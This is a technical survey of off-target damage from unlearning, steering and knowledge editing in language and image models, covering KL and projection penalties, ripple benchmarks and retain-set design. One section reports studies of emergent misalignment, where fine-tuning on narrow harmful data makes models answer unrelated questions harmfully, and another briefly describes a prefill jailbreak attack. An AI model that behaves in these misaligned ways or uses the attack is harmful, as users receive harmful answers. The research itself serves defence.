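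A retain-set penalty based on the ordinary loss allows the same cancellation, because better predictions on some texts can make up for worse ones on others. A KL penalty prevents this cancellation because KL divergence is never negative.

Language models can fail in this patchy way too. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to search for harmless prompts that an unlearned model can no longer handle. One model could not coherently answer a general question about how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. A search like this proves that such failures exist, but it doesn't measure how often users would encounter them.

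### Mean and tail in a steering audit

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, held the average off-target KL fixed and scored the mean and the tail of a steering vector's effect separately. They preregistered the audit's tests and thresholds. The main vector, made with contrastive activation addition, was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They adjusted its strength until the average KL over 16 tokens on a set of neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. For comparison, they did the same with 960 random directions of three types. Some were entirely random, some were random combinations of the eight main directions of the model's activations, and some were made from the same pairs of answers as the main vector, with the sign of each pair chosen at random.

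Luo and colleagues recorded how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the intended answer, in logits, on each of 128 sycophancy questions. Their "protected tail" score is the seventh-lowest of these shifts, roughly the fifth percentile. It therefore measures the intended effect on the questions where steering works worst, not off-target damage.

The vector worked well on average, with a mean shift of +4.23, but its tail was −1.50, so it pushed the model at least 1.5 logits the wrong way on seven questions. Its tail was not significantly better than that of any of the three types of random direction. Luo and colleagues caution that they never established how large an advantage the tail test could detect, so the vector may have an advantage that the test missed.

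Not every vector has a low tail. A further study used 512 questions per behaviour and defined the tail as the 26th-lowest shift. A vector against toxic language in Qwen3-14B had a mean of 1.12 and a tail of −0.29. A vector for making DeepSeek-V2-Lite continue English text in French had a mean of 1.23 and a tail of +0.53.

These results apply to retain-set penalties only by analogy, because they concern the target behaviour. But they support Raj's finding that interventions with the same average KL can have very different effects. When Luo and colleagues reversed the sycophancy vector within the same budget, the mean shift was −3.90.

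Another test in the audit measures something closer to off-target damage. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one with a user who asserts a wrong answer and one with a user who is right. A vector against sycophancy should make the model correct the first user without contradicting the second. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. Steering raised the score for correcting users who were wrong in all four combinations, but in three it also lowered the score when the user was right, as if the model had learned to disagree with everyone. Written answers showed less harm. According to human raters, steering raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of factually correct answers by 17.2 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3.1 points when the user was right. For Qwen3-14B, the changes were 1.6 points and zero. With only 64 facts, though, the raters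 could easily have missed a rare failure.

### What a larger λ costs

Strengthening the penalty by raising λ would shrink the rare failures as well as the average damage. The tradeoff depends on whether the intervention and the penalty push the weights in conflicting directions.

Take unlearning as the example. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the data to forget, which training tries to raise, and let g_r be the gradient of the loss on the retain set, which training tries to keep low. A small change Δ in the weights changes the retain loss by approximately

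ΔL_r ≈ g_r · Δ

A step of length ρ along g_f therefore changes the retain loss by ρ‖g_r‖cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is positive, the quickest way to forget also damages what the model should keep. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, found a positive cosine in every setting they measured. It was low when an image classifier had to forget a whole class, but high when it had to forget randomly chosen pictures and when a language model had to forget the invented authors in *TOFU*.

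With a penalty, the step becomes Δ = η(g_f − λg_r), where η is the learning rate. Suppose that both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is 0.8. Then the forget loss rises by η(1 − 0.8λ) and the retain loss changes by η(0.8 − λ):

| λ | Rise in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00η | +0.80η |
| 0.5 | 0.60η | +0.30η |
| 0.8 | 0.36η | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −0.45η |

Keeping the retain loss steady reduces the forgetting in each step by 64%, and at λ = 1.25 forgetting stops. If the cosine were 0.1, a λ of 0.1 would keep the retain loss steady and reduce forgetting by only 1%.

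A KL penalty behaves a little differently, because its gradient is zero at the original model. It offers no resistance to the first step and more as the model moves away. For small changes, McKinney and colleagues approximate the average KL on the retain set by ½ΔᵀGΔ, where G is a matrix that describes how strongly each change in the weights affects the retain predictions. Let g be the gradient of the target loss, which the intervention tries to lower. Minimising gᵀΔ + ½λΔᵀGΔ gives

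Δ = −G⁻¹g / λ

The target loss then falls by A/λ and the KL is A/(2λ²), where A = gᵀG⁻¹g. Doubling λ halves the intended change and cuts the average KL to a quarter. A is large when the intervention can use directions that hardly affect the retain predictions, and a given intended change then adds little KL.

This rule only holds close to the original model. Luo and colleagues confirmed that KL grows with the square of steering strength. The approximation also predicts that the behavioural effect stays proportional to the square root of the KL, but they found that it did not.

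### Projecting out conflicting gradients

Some methods adjust λ during training instead of fixing it in advance. In the first stage of their method, Cheng and colleagues raise the forget loss while requiring the loss on unrelated retain data to equal its original value. After each step, they increase λ if the retain loss is above that value and reduce it if it is below. *SAUL* (2026) instead minimises the retain loss while requiring the forget loss to reach a chosen level. Developers don't have to search for a good λ with these methods, but they still have to decide how much forgetting is enough or how much retain loss is acceptable. Both requirements apply to average losses.

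In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that, to first order, a small update leaves the loss on every retain example unchanged if and only if it is orthogonal to the loss gradients of all those examples. They therefore use projection to subtract from the forget gradient the part that lies in the space spanned by the retain gradients. Adding this step to SimNPO, an existing unlearning method, improved a measure of forgetting by up to 62% and the same measure on retained data by up to 31%.

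Zhou and colleagues argue that projection doesn't weaken forgetting, because the remaining step still makes progress unless the forget gradient lies entirely within the retain space. Cai and colleagues calculate how much progress remains after projecting out a single retain gradient. A step of fixed length makes sin φ times as much progress as it would without the projection, where φ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. That is 99.5% as much when the cosine of φ is 0.1, and 60% when it is 0.8.

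A method that projects out only the average retain gradient can still raise the loss on individual retain examples. Suppose a model has two weights, and two retain examples have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), so a small step ε along (0, 1) leaves the average loss unchanged but raises the first example's loss by ε and lowers the second's by ε. Projecting out both gradients would protect both examples but leave no direction for the intervention. Large models have far more weights, but each retain example with an independent gradient still removes one direction. Zhou and colleagues project out the individual gradients of a small batch, which protects those examples for that step. The main version of Cai and colleagues' method projects out only the batch's average gradient.

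Orthogonality removes only the first-order damage. Cai and colleagues show that a step of length ρ can still change the retain loss by up to ½Mρ², where M is the largest curvature of the retain loss along the step. These second-order changes add up over a long run. When they trained with the projected forgetting steps alone, retained performance fell in every setting. Their full method therefore adds a correction that lowers the retain loss.

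On *TOFU*, SimNPO, which uses no projection, protected retained skills better than Cai and colleagues' full method or PCGrad, a simpler projection method. A small Llama model had a utility score of 1.00 before unlearning. It scored 0.99 after SimNPO, 0.82 after the full method and 0.61 after PCGrad. SimNPO also removed about as much memorised text as the full method (0.36 against 0.38). The full method better resisted attempts to detect which data the model had trained on, scoring 0.74 against SimNPO's 0.44.

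### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

KL penalties can greatly reduce off-target damage. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested one against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave harmfully on unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The penalty compared each model with the original on the training data, without a separate retain set. Another model then judged the trained models' answers to 24 open-ended prompts unrelated to the training topic.

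With λ = 0.1, the penalty protected the 7B model's behaviour on questions that the penalty's data did not contain. The share of misaligned answers fell from 25.3% to 2.2% after training on legal advice, from 19.8% to 1.6% after medical advice, from 26.3% to 2.0% after security advice, and from 4.0% to 0.4% after insecure code. These are reductions of 90% to 92%, although the paper's discussion gives the figure as about 95%. The share of incoherent answers also fell, from 11–23% to 0.5–2.3%.

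Even the best of these results was several times worse than the untouched model's 0.08% rate of misaligned answers. The 32B model still gave misaligned answers 5.8% of the time after training on legal advice.

The penalty also weakened what the models learned from the training data. Kaczér and colleagues measured this by counting bad answers within the training topic. Bad medical advice here stands for whatever a customer wants to teach the model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7B model for different values of λ, each from a single run.

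| λ | Code training: unrelated questions | Code training: coding tasks | Medical training: unrelated questions | Medical training: medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 | 51.60 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 5.68 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

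No single λ was best for both code and medical advice. For code, λ = 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and almost none of the learned behaviour, but for medical advice it removed only about half of the misalignment. Raising λ to 0.1 removed 92% of the misalignment for medical advice, but also nearly a third of the learned behaviour.

A penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task in which the symbols change meaning, so that "+" might stand for multiplication. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the three altered versions to 30–38%. With the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On arithmetic with the usual meanings, the penalised model scored 48.2%, compared with 37.0% after ordinary training.

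The model could still learn some unfamiliar material with the penalty. On reading questions in Faroese, it scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary training and 44.6% after training with the penalty. The difference may be that the altered arithmetic contradicts something the original model knows well, whereas Faroese mostly adds to what it knows. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would hurt performance on real tasks.

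The strength of the penalty also mattered in reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, a 3B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 87.7% with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and 78.3% with 0.3. With 1.0, it ended at 61.3%, below where it had started.

The KL penalty interferes with learning partly because it is measured on the same data the model is supposed to learn from. Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing in separate harmless examples, equal to 5% of the training data and chosen because misaligned models predict them poorly. This reduced broad misalignment in the 7B model by 94% on average, left the learned behaviour intact and allowed the model to learn the altered arithmetic. However, 11% to 15% of its answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, far more than with the KL penalty.

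### Training a model to tolerate steering

KL-then-steer, the 2024 method from *Steering Without Side Effects*, avoids some of this conflict because its penalty and its target use different prompts. At most training steps, the method applies a randomly chosen steering vector at a random strength and adjusts the model's weights to keep its predictions on ordinary questions close to those of the original, unsteered model. At the remaining steps, it trains without steering so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The developer then steers the trained model towards refusing harmful requests. The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat.

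The benefit was large at moderate strength and much smaller at high strength. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 rates out of 10.

| Steering strength | Original model | After KL-then-steer training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 |

At strength 0.5, steering made the original model lose 0.48 points and the trained model 0.20. At 0.75, the losses were 1.86 and 1.46, so the training prevented only about a fifth of the damage. Only the higher strength substantially reduced the success of the hardest attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. That attack succeeded against the trained model 90% of the time without steering, 88% at strength 0.5 and 74% at 0.75.

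*Steering Without Side Effects* also tests a way to avoid the damage without retraining, by steering only the prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. With a separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, as the classifier, the original model did about as well as the KL-then-steer model did without a classifier. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the MT-Bench prompts, so none of them were steered. A classifier that reads the model's own activations uses less compute, but it wrongly flagged 20% of them. Those prompts get the full effect of steering, and the benchmark average understates the damage to them because it includes the 80% that were not steered.

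## Damage to knowledge close to the target

The damage hidden by an average often affects material similar to the target. For example, when the image classifier described above was trained to forget aquarium fish, it also lost the four other classes of fish but kept almost everything else. A model uses many of the same internal features for similar inputs, so training that changes its response to one input also changes its response to similar ones. The retain set often does little to prevent this because its contents are very different from the target. Encyclopedia text and everyday instructions, for instance, rarely activate the features that the target shares with similar material.

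### Why the damage concentrates near the target

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out the effect for a linear model, whose prediction on an input x is θ·x. Suppose that gradient ascent on the squared error makes the model forget one example with input x_f. Each step adds a multiple of x_f to the weights, so the prediction on another input x_q moves in proportion to the overlap x_q·x_f. If the error on the forgotten example starts at e and the step size is η, then after T steps the prediction on x_q has moved by

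e · (x_q·x_f / ‖x_f‖²) · ( (1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1 )

where the superscript T is a power. Suppose that all inputs have length 1, η is 0.05 and training takes 10 steps. The last factor is then 1.1¹⁰ − 1, or about 1.59. The prediction moves by 1.43e on an input whose cosine with x_f is 0.9, and by 0.16e on one whose cosine is 0.1. Dolgova and Stich prove that the average extra loss, compared with a model retrained without the example, is proportional to (x_q·x_f)², apart from a term that shrinks as the training data grow. The closer input therefore suffers 81 times as much extra loss as the more distant one.

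In a neural network, off-target damage depends on overlap between internal representations rather than between raw inputs. Dolgova and Stich illustrate this with a classifier of handwritten digits that had to forget every 9. Digits whose representations were closer to those of the 9s lost more accuracy.

Training on retained examples during unlearning reduces the damage but may not remove it. Dolgova and Stich analyse a two-class classifier that keeps learning the correct labels of the retained examples, while each forgotten example receives a new random label at every step. On average, the random labels train the classifier to be undecided about the forgotten examples, with a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 0. If the model has at least as many weights as training examples, and training runs to convergence with very little weight decay, it agrees with a retrained model on every retained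 example but can disagree on new inputs. If a new input is r + f, where r is a combination of retained examples and f is a combination of forgotten ones, the unlearned model's logit equals the retrained model's logit for r alone, so whatever f should have contributed is missing.

In a toy case, a model has two weights, one retained example at (1, 0) with a logit of 2, and one forgotten example at (0.8, 0.6). The retrained model has the smallest weights that fit the retained example, (2, 0). It has never seen the forgotten example, but gives it a logit of 1.6, or a probability of 0.83, because the two examples are similar. The unlearned model has to give the retained example a logit of 2 and the forgotten example a logit of 0, which requires the weights (2, −2.67). For a new input halfway between the two examples, at (0.9, 0.3), the retrained model gives a probability of 0.86 and the unlearned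 model 0.73. A retain-set penalty can't detect this difference, because the two models give the same output on the retained example.

Dolgova and Stich call this problem target mismatch. Training on random labels pushes the model towards predictions on the forgotten examples that a retrained model would not make, and the error spreads to similar examples. More training on the retain set can't fully correct it, so Dolgova and Stich propose better labels for the forgotten examples.

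### Unlearned classifiers compared with retrained ones

Dolgova and Stich tested this on CIFAR-100 by removing half of the training pictures of couches. The other half stayed in the retain set, so a good method had to forget some couches and keep recognising others. They compared each unlearned classifier with one retrained without the deleted pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted data affected the weights and subtracts that effect.

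| Method | All retained pictures | Retained couches | New couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 70.6 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
| Training on retained pictures only | 94.1 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 79.0 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 53.4 |

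Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points over all retained pictures but by 33.1 points on the retained couches. Influence unlearning lowered it by only 0.3 points overall but by about 25 points on the retained couches. Despite this damage, neither method produced much forgetting. After either method, the model still recognised about 70% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model.

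The damage extended beyond couches. Dolgova and Stich sorted all the pictures by their similarity to the deleted ones. The unlearned classifiers differed most from the retrained one on the most similar pictures, both among retained training pictures and among pictures that no model had trained on.

The last row of the table shows their own method. They train a small network, the local teacher, on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones. Its predictions for the deleted pictures approximate those of a retrained model, and they use these predictions as labels. The original classifier then trains on the deleted pictures with these labels, together with the whole retain set. The procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

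The teacher needs to be trained on close neighbours of the deleted pictures. When it was trained on randomly chosen retained pictures instead, the final classifier recognised only 20.0% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model, and its accuracy on new couches fell from 43.0% to 37.6%. Its accuracy on retained couches hardly changed (97.6%), so testing on the retained pictures would not have revealed the problem.

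Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern with five other classes and with pictures of house numbers. All of these experiments used image classifiers and forget sets in which the pictures resembled one another. They don't show how large the effect is in language models, which can rarely be compared with a retrained model.

### How far the damage reaches in language models

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how the damage from unlearning changes with distance from the target. For any topic c, they define the loss of knowledge as

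Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

where U is accuracy on questions about the topic, θ is the original model and θ′ the unlearned one. The ripple curve then gives, for each distance x, the average loss over all topics at that distance from the target c₀:

R(x) = average of Δ(c) over topics c with d(c₀, c) = x

Their targets come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons or launching cyberattacks. A language model assigned a topic to each of the 1,273 biology questions, such as "Bacillus anthracis" for a question about how anthrax toxin is produced. This gave 584 seed topics. For each seed, a search system ranked English Wikipedia articles by their similarity to it and kept the nearest 1,000. An article's rank in that list is its distance from the seed. One language model then extracted facts from each article, and another used them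 to write five questions per article, each with four possible answers. This produced 352,961 questions on about 70,000 topics.

For the seed "Influenza B virus", the ten nearest articles include those on influenza A and the 2009 pandemic virus. Avian influenza and viral pneumonia rank between 10 and 50, and rhinovirus between 50 and 100. Ranks 250 to 500 include general subjects such as herd immunity and DNA sequencing. Beyond 500, most articles are unrelated to influenza.

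Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using models that other researchers had unlearned and published. With all eight methods, the models lost accuracy on the topics nearest the target, and accuracy generally recovered with distance from it. Some loss remained beyond distance 50, among topics that are related to a hazard but mostly harmless.

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and TAR, which is designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, both lost more than 25% of the original accuracy at distance 1. Their losses persisted at every distance. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased. Losses were more moderate for a version of RMU with adversarial training, representation rerouting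 (which turns the activations on unwanted topics in unrelated directions) and PB&J, which projects activations. Rerouting and PB&J were close to the original accuracy at large distances.

Stronger forgetting near the target generally came with more damage far from it. Rinberg and colleagues checked this at distances 1, 50 and 500, using eight checkpoints from each method's training. RMU's accuracy fell steadily. ELM's fell early and then partly recovered, so the amount of off-target damage also depends on when training stops.

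The shape of the curve seems to depend more on the method than on the model. When Rinberg and colleagues compared ELM on Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and the much larger Yi-34B, the four curves were nearly identical. This is good evidence for ELM, but it doesn't show that the other seven methods are as consistent across models.

Two features of the benchmark make the far end of the curves hard to interpret. It measures distance by rank rather than degree of similarity, so the 400th article may still be closely related to influenza, while for a topic with little coverage the 50th may already be off the subject. Crowd workers also agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one article was among the nearest ten and the other was far away, but did no better than chance when comparing articles ranked 100 to 250 with those ranked 500 to 1,000.

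The same question also counts at several distances, because an article can be far from one seed and close to another. On average, each question appears at almost eight places on the curve. An article on plague bacteria might add to the damage at distance 700 from one seed even though it is right next to another. Rinberg and colleagues chose this rule for simplicity. It probably makes the curves flatter than counting each question only at its smallest distance would, and it may account for some of the apparent damage to distant topics.

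### Why MMLU showed so little loss

Earlier evaluations of these unlearning methods found minimal loss on general benchmarks. Rinberg and colleagues point out that researchers usually test retained knowledge on a broad benchmark such as MMLU, which comes from a different distribution than the forget set and overlaps with it to an unknown degree. Most MMLU questions are so far from the target that severe damage to knowledge close to it barely changes the overall score.

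Overall MMLU accuracy can change little even when accuracy on subjects close to the target falls sharply. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces results for RMU on the model Zephyr-7B in which overall accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1% after unlearning. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. Virology makes up only 166 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions, so if every question counts equally, losing nearly all measurable knowledge of virology lowers the overall score by only 0.3 points.

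Peleg and colleagues found the same contrast when they made a small Llama model forget four topics in turn. The five methods they compared left MMLU accuracy between 57.2% and 58.9%, compared with 58.0% before unlearning. On the facts closest to the forgotten topics, the model's score fell from 44.0% to between 17.3% and 38.7%, depending on the method. JensUn, the method with the highest MMLU accuracy, lowered the score on those facts by 18.7 points.

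### Putting neighbours into the retain set

If distant retain data are part of the cause, adding neighbours should reduce the damage. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) tested this in *I-CARE* with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the unlearning method SPARE to make the generator produce a picture of the moon when asked for a football field. They ran SPARE with a default retain set, one with only sports scenes, and one with no sports scenes. The table gives the change in CLIP score, which measures how well a generated picture matches its description. Lower numbers mean more damage.

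| Scene | Default set | Sports only | No sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (target) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Outdoor basketball court | −13.0 | +0.1 | −15.9 |
| Indoor tennis court | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Average of five other scenes | +0.2 | −1.1 | −0.3 |

Without sports in the retain set, the generator forgot basketball and tennis courts about as much as the football field itself. Adding sports to the retain set prevented almost all of this damage without weakening the forgetting of the football field, even though the gradients for a target and its close neighbours can conflict, as in the unlearning experiments above.

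The default column suggests that including neighbours in the retain set isn't enough to protect them. Under *I-CARE*'s rules, each retain set should contain all the other scenes in the collection, so the default set should have included the sports courts among many unrelated places. The courts still lost 9.7 points on average. A likely reason is that a few sports scenes among about a hundred had little influence on training, though Benitez Pereira and colleagues did not test this by varying the proportion.

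The experiment covered only one target and one method. The original and unlearned generators also started from different random seeds, which adds noise. For example, the score for a pharmacy rose by 3.3 points with the default set, for no obvious reason. Noise of that size can't explain differences of 14 to 16 points on all four courts.

Similarity is only a rough guide to which neighbours need protection. When Benitez Pereira and colleagues removed the giant schnauzer with a different method, the damage was greatest for the four most similar dog breeds, and two of them lost more than the schnauzer itself. But when they removed an indoor ice rink, the damage was greater for a boxing ring than for a waterfall, which was more similar to the rink by their measure.

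### Different ways of being close

A question can resemble the target in subject, in sentence form, or only in a shared word. The richer retain set that Peleg and colleagues built covers all three. For the Challenger disaster, the facts closest in subject are about the same space shuttle but not the accident, such as the year of its first flight. A question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run the 100 metres has the same form as one about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench, shares only the name "Challenger".

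The simpler comparison set covered related topics, but had no questions about aspects of the Challenger shuttle other than the disaster, and none chosen for their form or wording. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions that each model answered correctly after training on the simpler set. GradDiff, NPO and PDU train on the correct answers to the retain questions. JensUn and its successor JensUn++ instead keep the model's whole output distribution close to the original.

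| Model | General knowledge | Same shuttle, other facts | Same sentence form | Shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 44 | 36 | 70 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 85 | 16 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 87 | 12 | 20 | 64 |
| RMU | 84 | 0 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn | 88 | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 0 | 36 | 70 |

Four of the six methods erased every fact about the shuttle that the test measured, and three of those four kept general knowledge scores within two points of the original. Nothing in the training data distinguished the accident from the shuttle, so the models forgot both. Peleg and colleagues conclude that a model forgets the target and any neighbouring knowledge that the retain data don't separate from it.

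The form of the penalty also seems to matter. On more distant topics, the original model answered 47.6% of the questions correctly. The three methods that train on the correct answers scored between 18.8% and 38.0%, while RMU and the two versions of JensUn, which keep the model's outputs or activations close to the original's, scored between 43.2% and 44.8%. The methods also differ in how they cause forgetting, so the penalty may not fully explain the gap.

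Training on the richer data also improved forgetting for NPO and PDU. NPO's models still revealed 96% of the target facts under at least one kind of question after training on the simpler set, but only 12% after training on the richer one. The figure fell from 92% to 36% for PDU and stayed at 100% for RMU. Much of the improvement probably comes from the more varied questions about the disaster itself, but the result shows that forgetting can improve even when the retain set includes close neighbours.

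### A forgotten word in the wrong place

In 2024, Thaker and colleagues showed that a single word from the forget topic could disrupt answers on unrelated subjects. In MMLU questions, they replaced a randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the data used to unlearn hazardous biology. They left out questions that asked which option was not true, so the change should not have made the questions harder. The original Zephyr-7B model generally scored higher with the change. But after unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy across MMLU dropped by 28 percentage points, to near the level of guessing. A version of RMU with adversarial training did even worse.

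A likely reason is that RMU disrupts the model's activations on text from the forget set. If training ties this disruption to a few words characteristic of that text, any one of them can trigger it in other text too. The model may still retain the answer to a chemistry or history question but be unable to give it when the question contains one of those words.

Thaker and colleagues found a related failure with *TOFU*'s invented authors. They put a question about a forgotten author and a question about a remembered one in the same prompt. A retrained model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, could answer both. Gradient ascent scored about the same on retain questions whether they were asked alone or in a pair, but its score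 on those asked alone was lower than that of the other two methods.

Later work confirmed that words can trigger the damage. Peleg and colleagues asked their unlearned models which letter is the first to repeat in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After training on the simpler data, every method except JensUn++ produced a wrong answer or nonsense. The RMU model failed whenever "Challenger" was capitalized, but never when it was in lower case. It had therefore linked the unlearning to a particular string of characters rather than to the accident. The damage can be avoided, since JensUn++'s score on questions with a shared word stayed at 70% even without such questions in its retain set.

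### When losing a neighbour is legitimate

Some losses near the target are not damage, because a model retrained without the deleted data may show them too. In Dolgova and Stich's experiment, the retrained classifier recognised 49.6% of new couches, whereas the one that only continued training on the retained pictures recognised 58.6%. If the aim is to match retraining, the second classifier's extra nine points are a flaw, because they suggest that it still benefits from the deleted pictures.

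When the target is hazardous knowledge, some loss of nearby knowledge may be unavoidable. Rinberg and colleagues describe a case in which a dangerous concept depends on simpler ones that also support harmless knowledge. Removing the dangerous concept may then require removing useful knowledge too, because a model that keeps all the simpler concepts may be able to reconstruct the dangerous one.

Unlearning can spread too little to nearby topics. In the *RippleBench* tests, the unlearned models did much better on questions about the nearest topics than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues infer that the methods had suppressed particular examples and left much of the underlying knowledge intact. The questions themselves may explain some of the gap, because WMDP's ask for expert knowledge and *RippleBench*'s come from encyclopedia articles. A check with crowd workers found that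 the quality of *RippleBench*'s questions did not change with distance from the target, but it did not compare them with WMDP's.

A developer may even rely on unlearning to spread to related knowledge. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* reports that a model can lose harmful knowledge that its unlearning data never mentioned, which helps defend it against jailbreaks. The shared features that make a model forget harmless virology along with bioweapons can also make it forget how to commit one crime when it is trained to forget another.

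Which nearby knowledge a model can acceptably lose depends on the purpose of the intervention. If someone asks a company to remove their personal details, there is no reason for the model to forget other people in the same profession. If the aim is to prevent the development of biological weapons, a developer might accept some loss of knowledge about anthrax but not about herd immunity. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately don't prescribe an ideal ripple curve, beyond saying that losses should be large close to the target and small far away.

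Many benchmarks don't clearly separate the knowledge a model should lose from the knowledge it should keep. WMDP lists virology among the subjects to keep, but RMU, the unlearning method it introduced, reduced accuracy on virology to the level of guessing. WMDP doesn't specify which virology is hazardous, so nobody can say how much of that loss was damage. Some facts near a target also have to change because they logically depend on it, and a retain set that keeps the old versions would preserve errors.

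## Facts that should change when an edited fact changes

A successful knowledge edit, such as changing a person's nationality, also changes the answer to every question that depends on the edited fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model must add, change or drop to stay consistent with it. Some later work, including *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), uses the same term for unintended changes, such as the damage to similar topics that *RippleBench* measures, but the logical ripple effect includes only changes that should happen.

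### One edit and its consequences

If an editor changes Martin Luther King Jr.'s country of citizenship from the United States to Vietnam, some other answers must change too. The capital of King's country becomes Hanoi, and its official language becomes Vietnamese. The nationality of the person who wrote "Letter from Birmingham Jail" also changes, because King wrote it.

Other facts must stay the same. King was still born in Atlanta and still married Coretta Scott. Washington is still the capital of the United States, and Rosa Parks is still American.

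The edit doesn't determine whether King held both citizenships, which country he lived in, or which language he spoke. Cohen and colleagues distinguish edits that replace an answer from edits that add one, which settles whether King is still American but not where he lived.

### Why a penalty on change cannot separate them

A KL penalty measures how far an answer's probabilities move, and a required change can move them as far as an error does. Suppose the original model gives Washington a probability of 0.95 and Hanoi 0.05 as the capital of King's country, and a consistent edit reverses the two. The divergence is 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65 nats. If the edit also wrongly moved King's birthplace from Atlanta to Hanoi with the same probabilities, the divergence for that answer would be 2.65 nats too.

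If the retain set contains the question about the capital of King's country, the penalty pushes the model back toward answering Washington. The edited model may then name Vietnam as King's country and Washington as its capital. A penalty based on the ordinary loss has the same effect, because it trains the model on the old answer. Leaving the question out of the retain set removes this pressure, but it doesn't make the answer change.

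A covariance penalty makes the facts even harder to separate. The editor takes the key at the last token of the subject's name. When the name comes before the words that specify citizenship or birthplace, those words cannot affect the key, so both facts have the same key. A penalty that depends only on keys therefore protects both facts or neither. With null-space projection, if King's key were among the preserved keys, the layer's output for King could not change and the edit would fail.

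### The same fact in other words

An edited model should at least give the new fact when a question is reworded. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that the covariance penalty can prevent this when an editor changes several facts about one subject. They edited models with plain statements, such as one naming the CEO of Apple, but the models often failed to give the new answers when asked for the same facts in questions with instructions attached.

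Liu and colleagues explain the failure by comparing two lengths. The activation deviation is how far the edit's contribution to the layer's output moves when the wording changes, ‖ΔW(k′ − k)‖, where k is the key from the original statement and k′ is the key from the new wording. The tolerance radius is the largest random disturbance of the output at which the model still reliably gives the new answer. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the deviation averaged 26.1 with the covariance matrix and 17.4 with an identity matrix. The tolerance was 23.3, so only the identity matrix kept the average deviation within it. For facts edited in isolation, the tolerance was 92.9, which may be why earlier tests of single edits did not reveal the problem.

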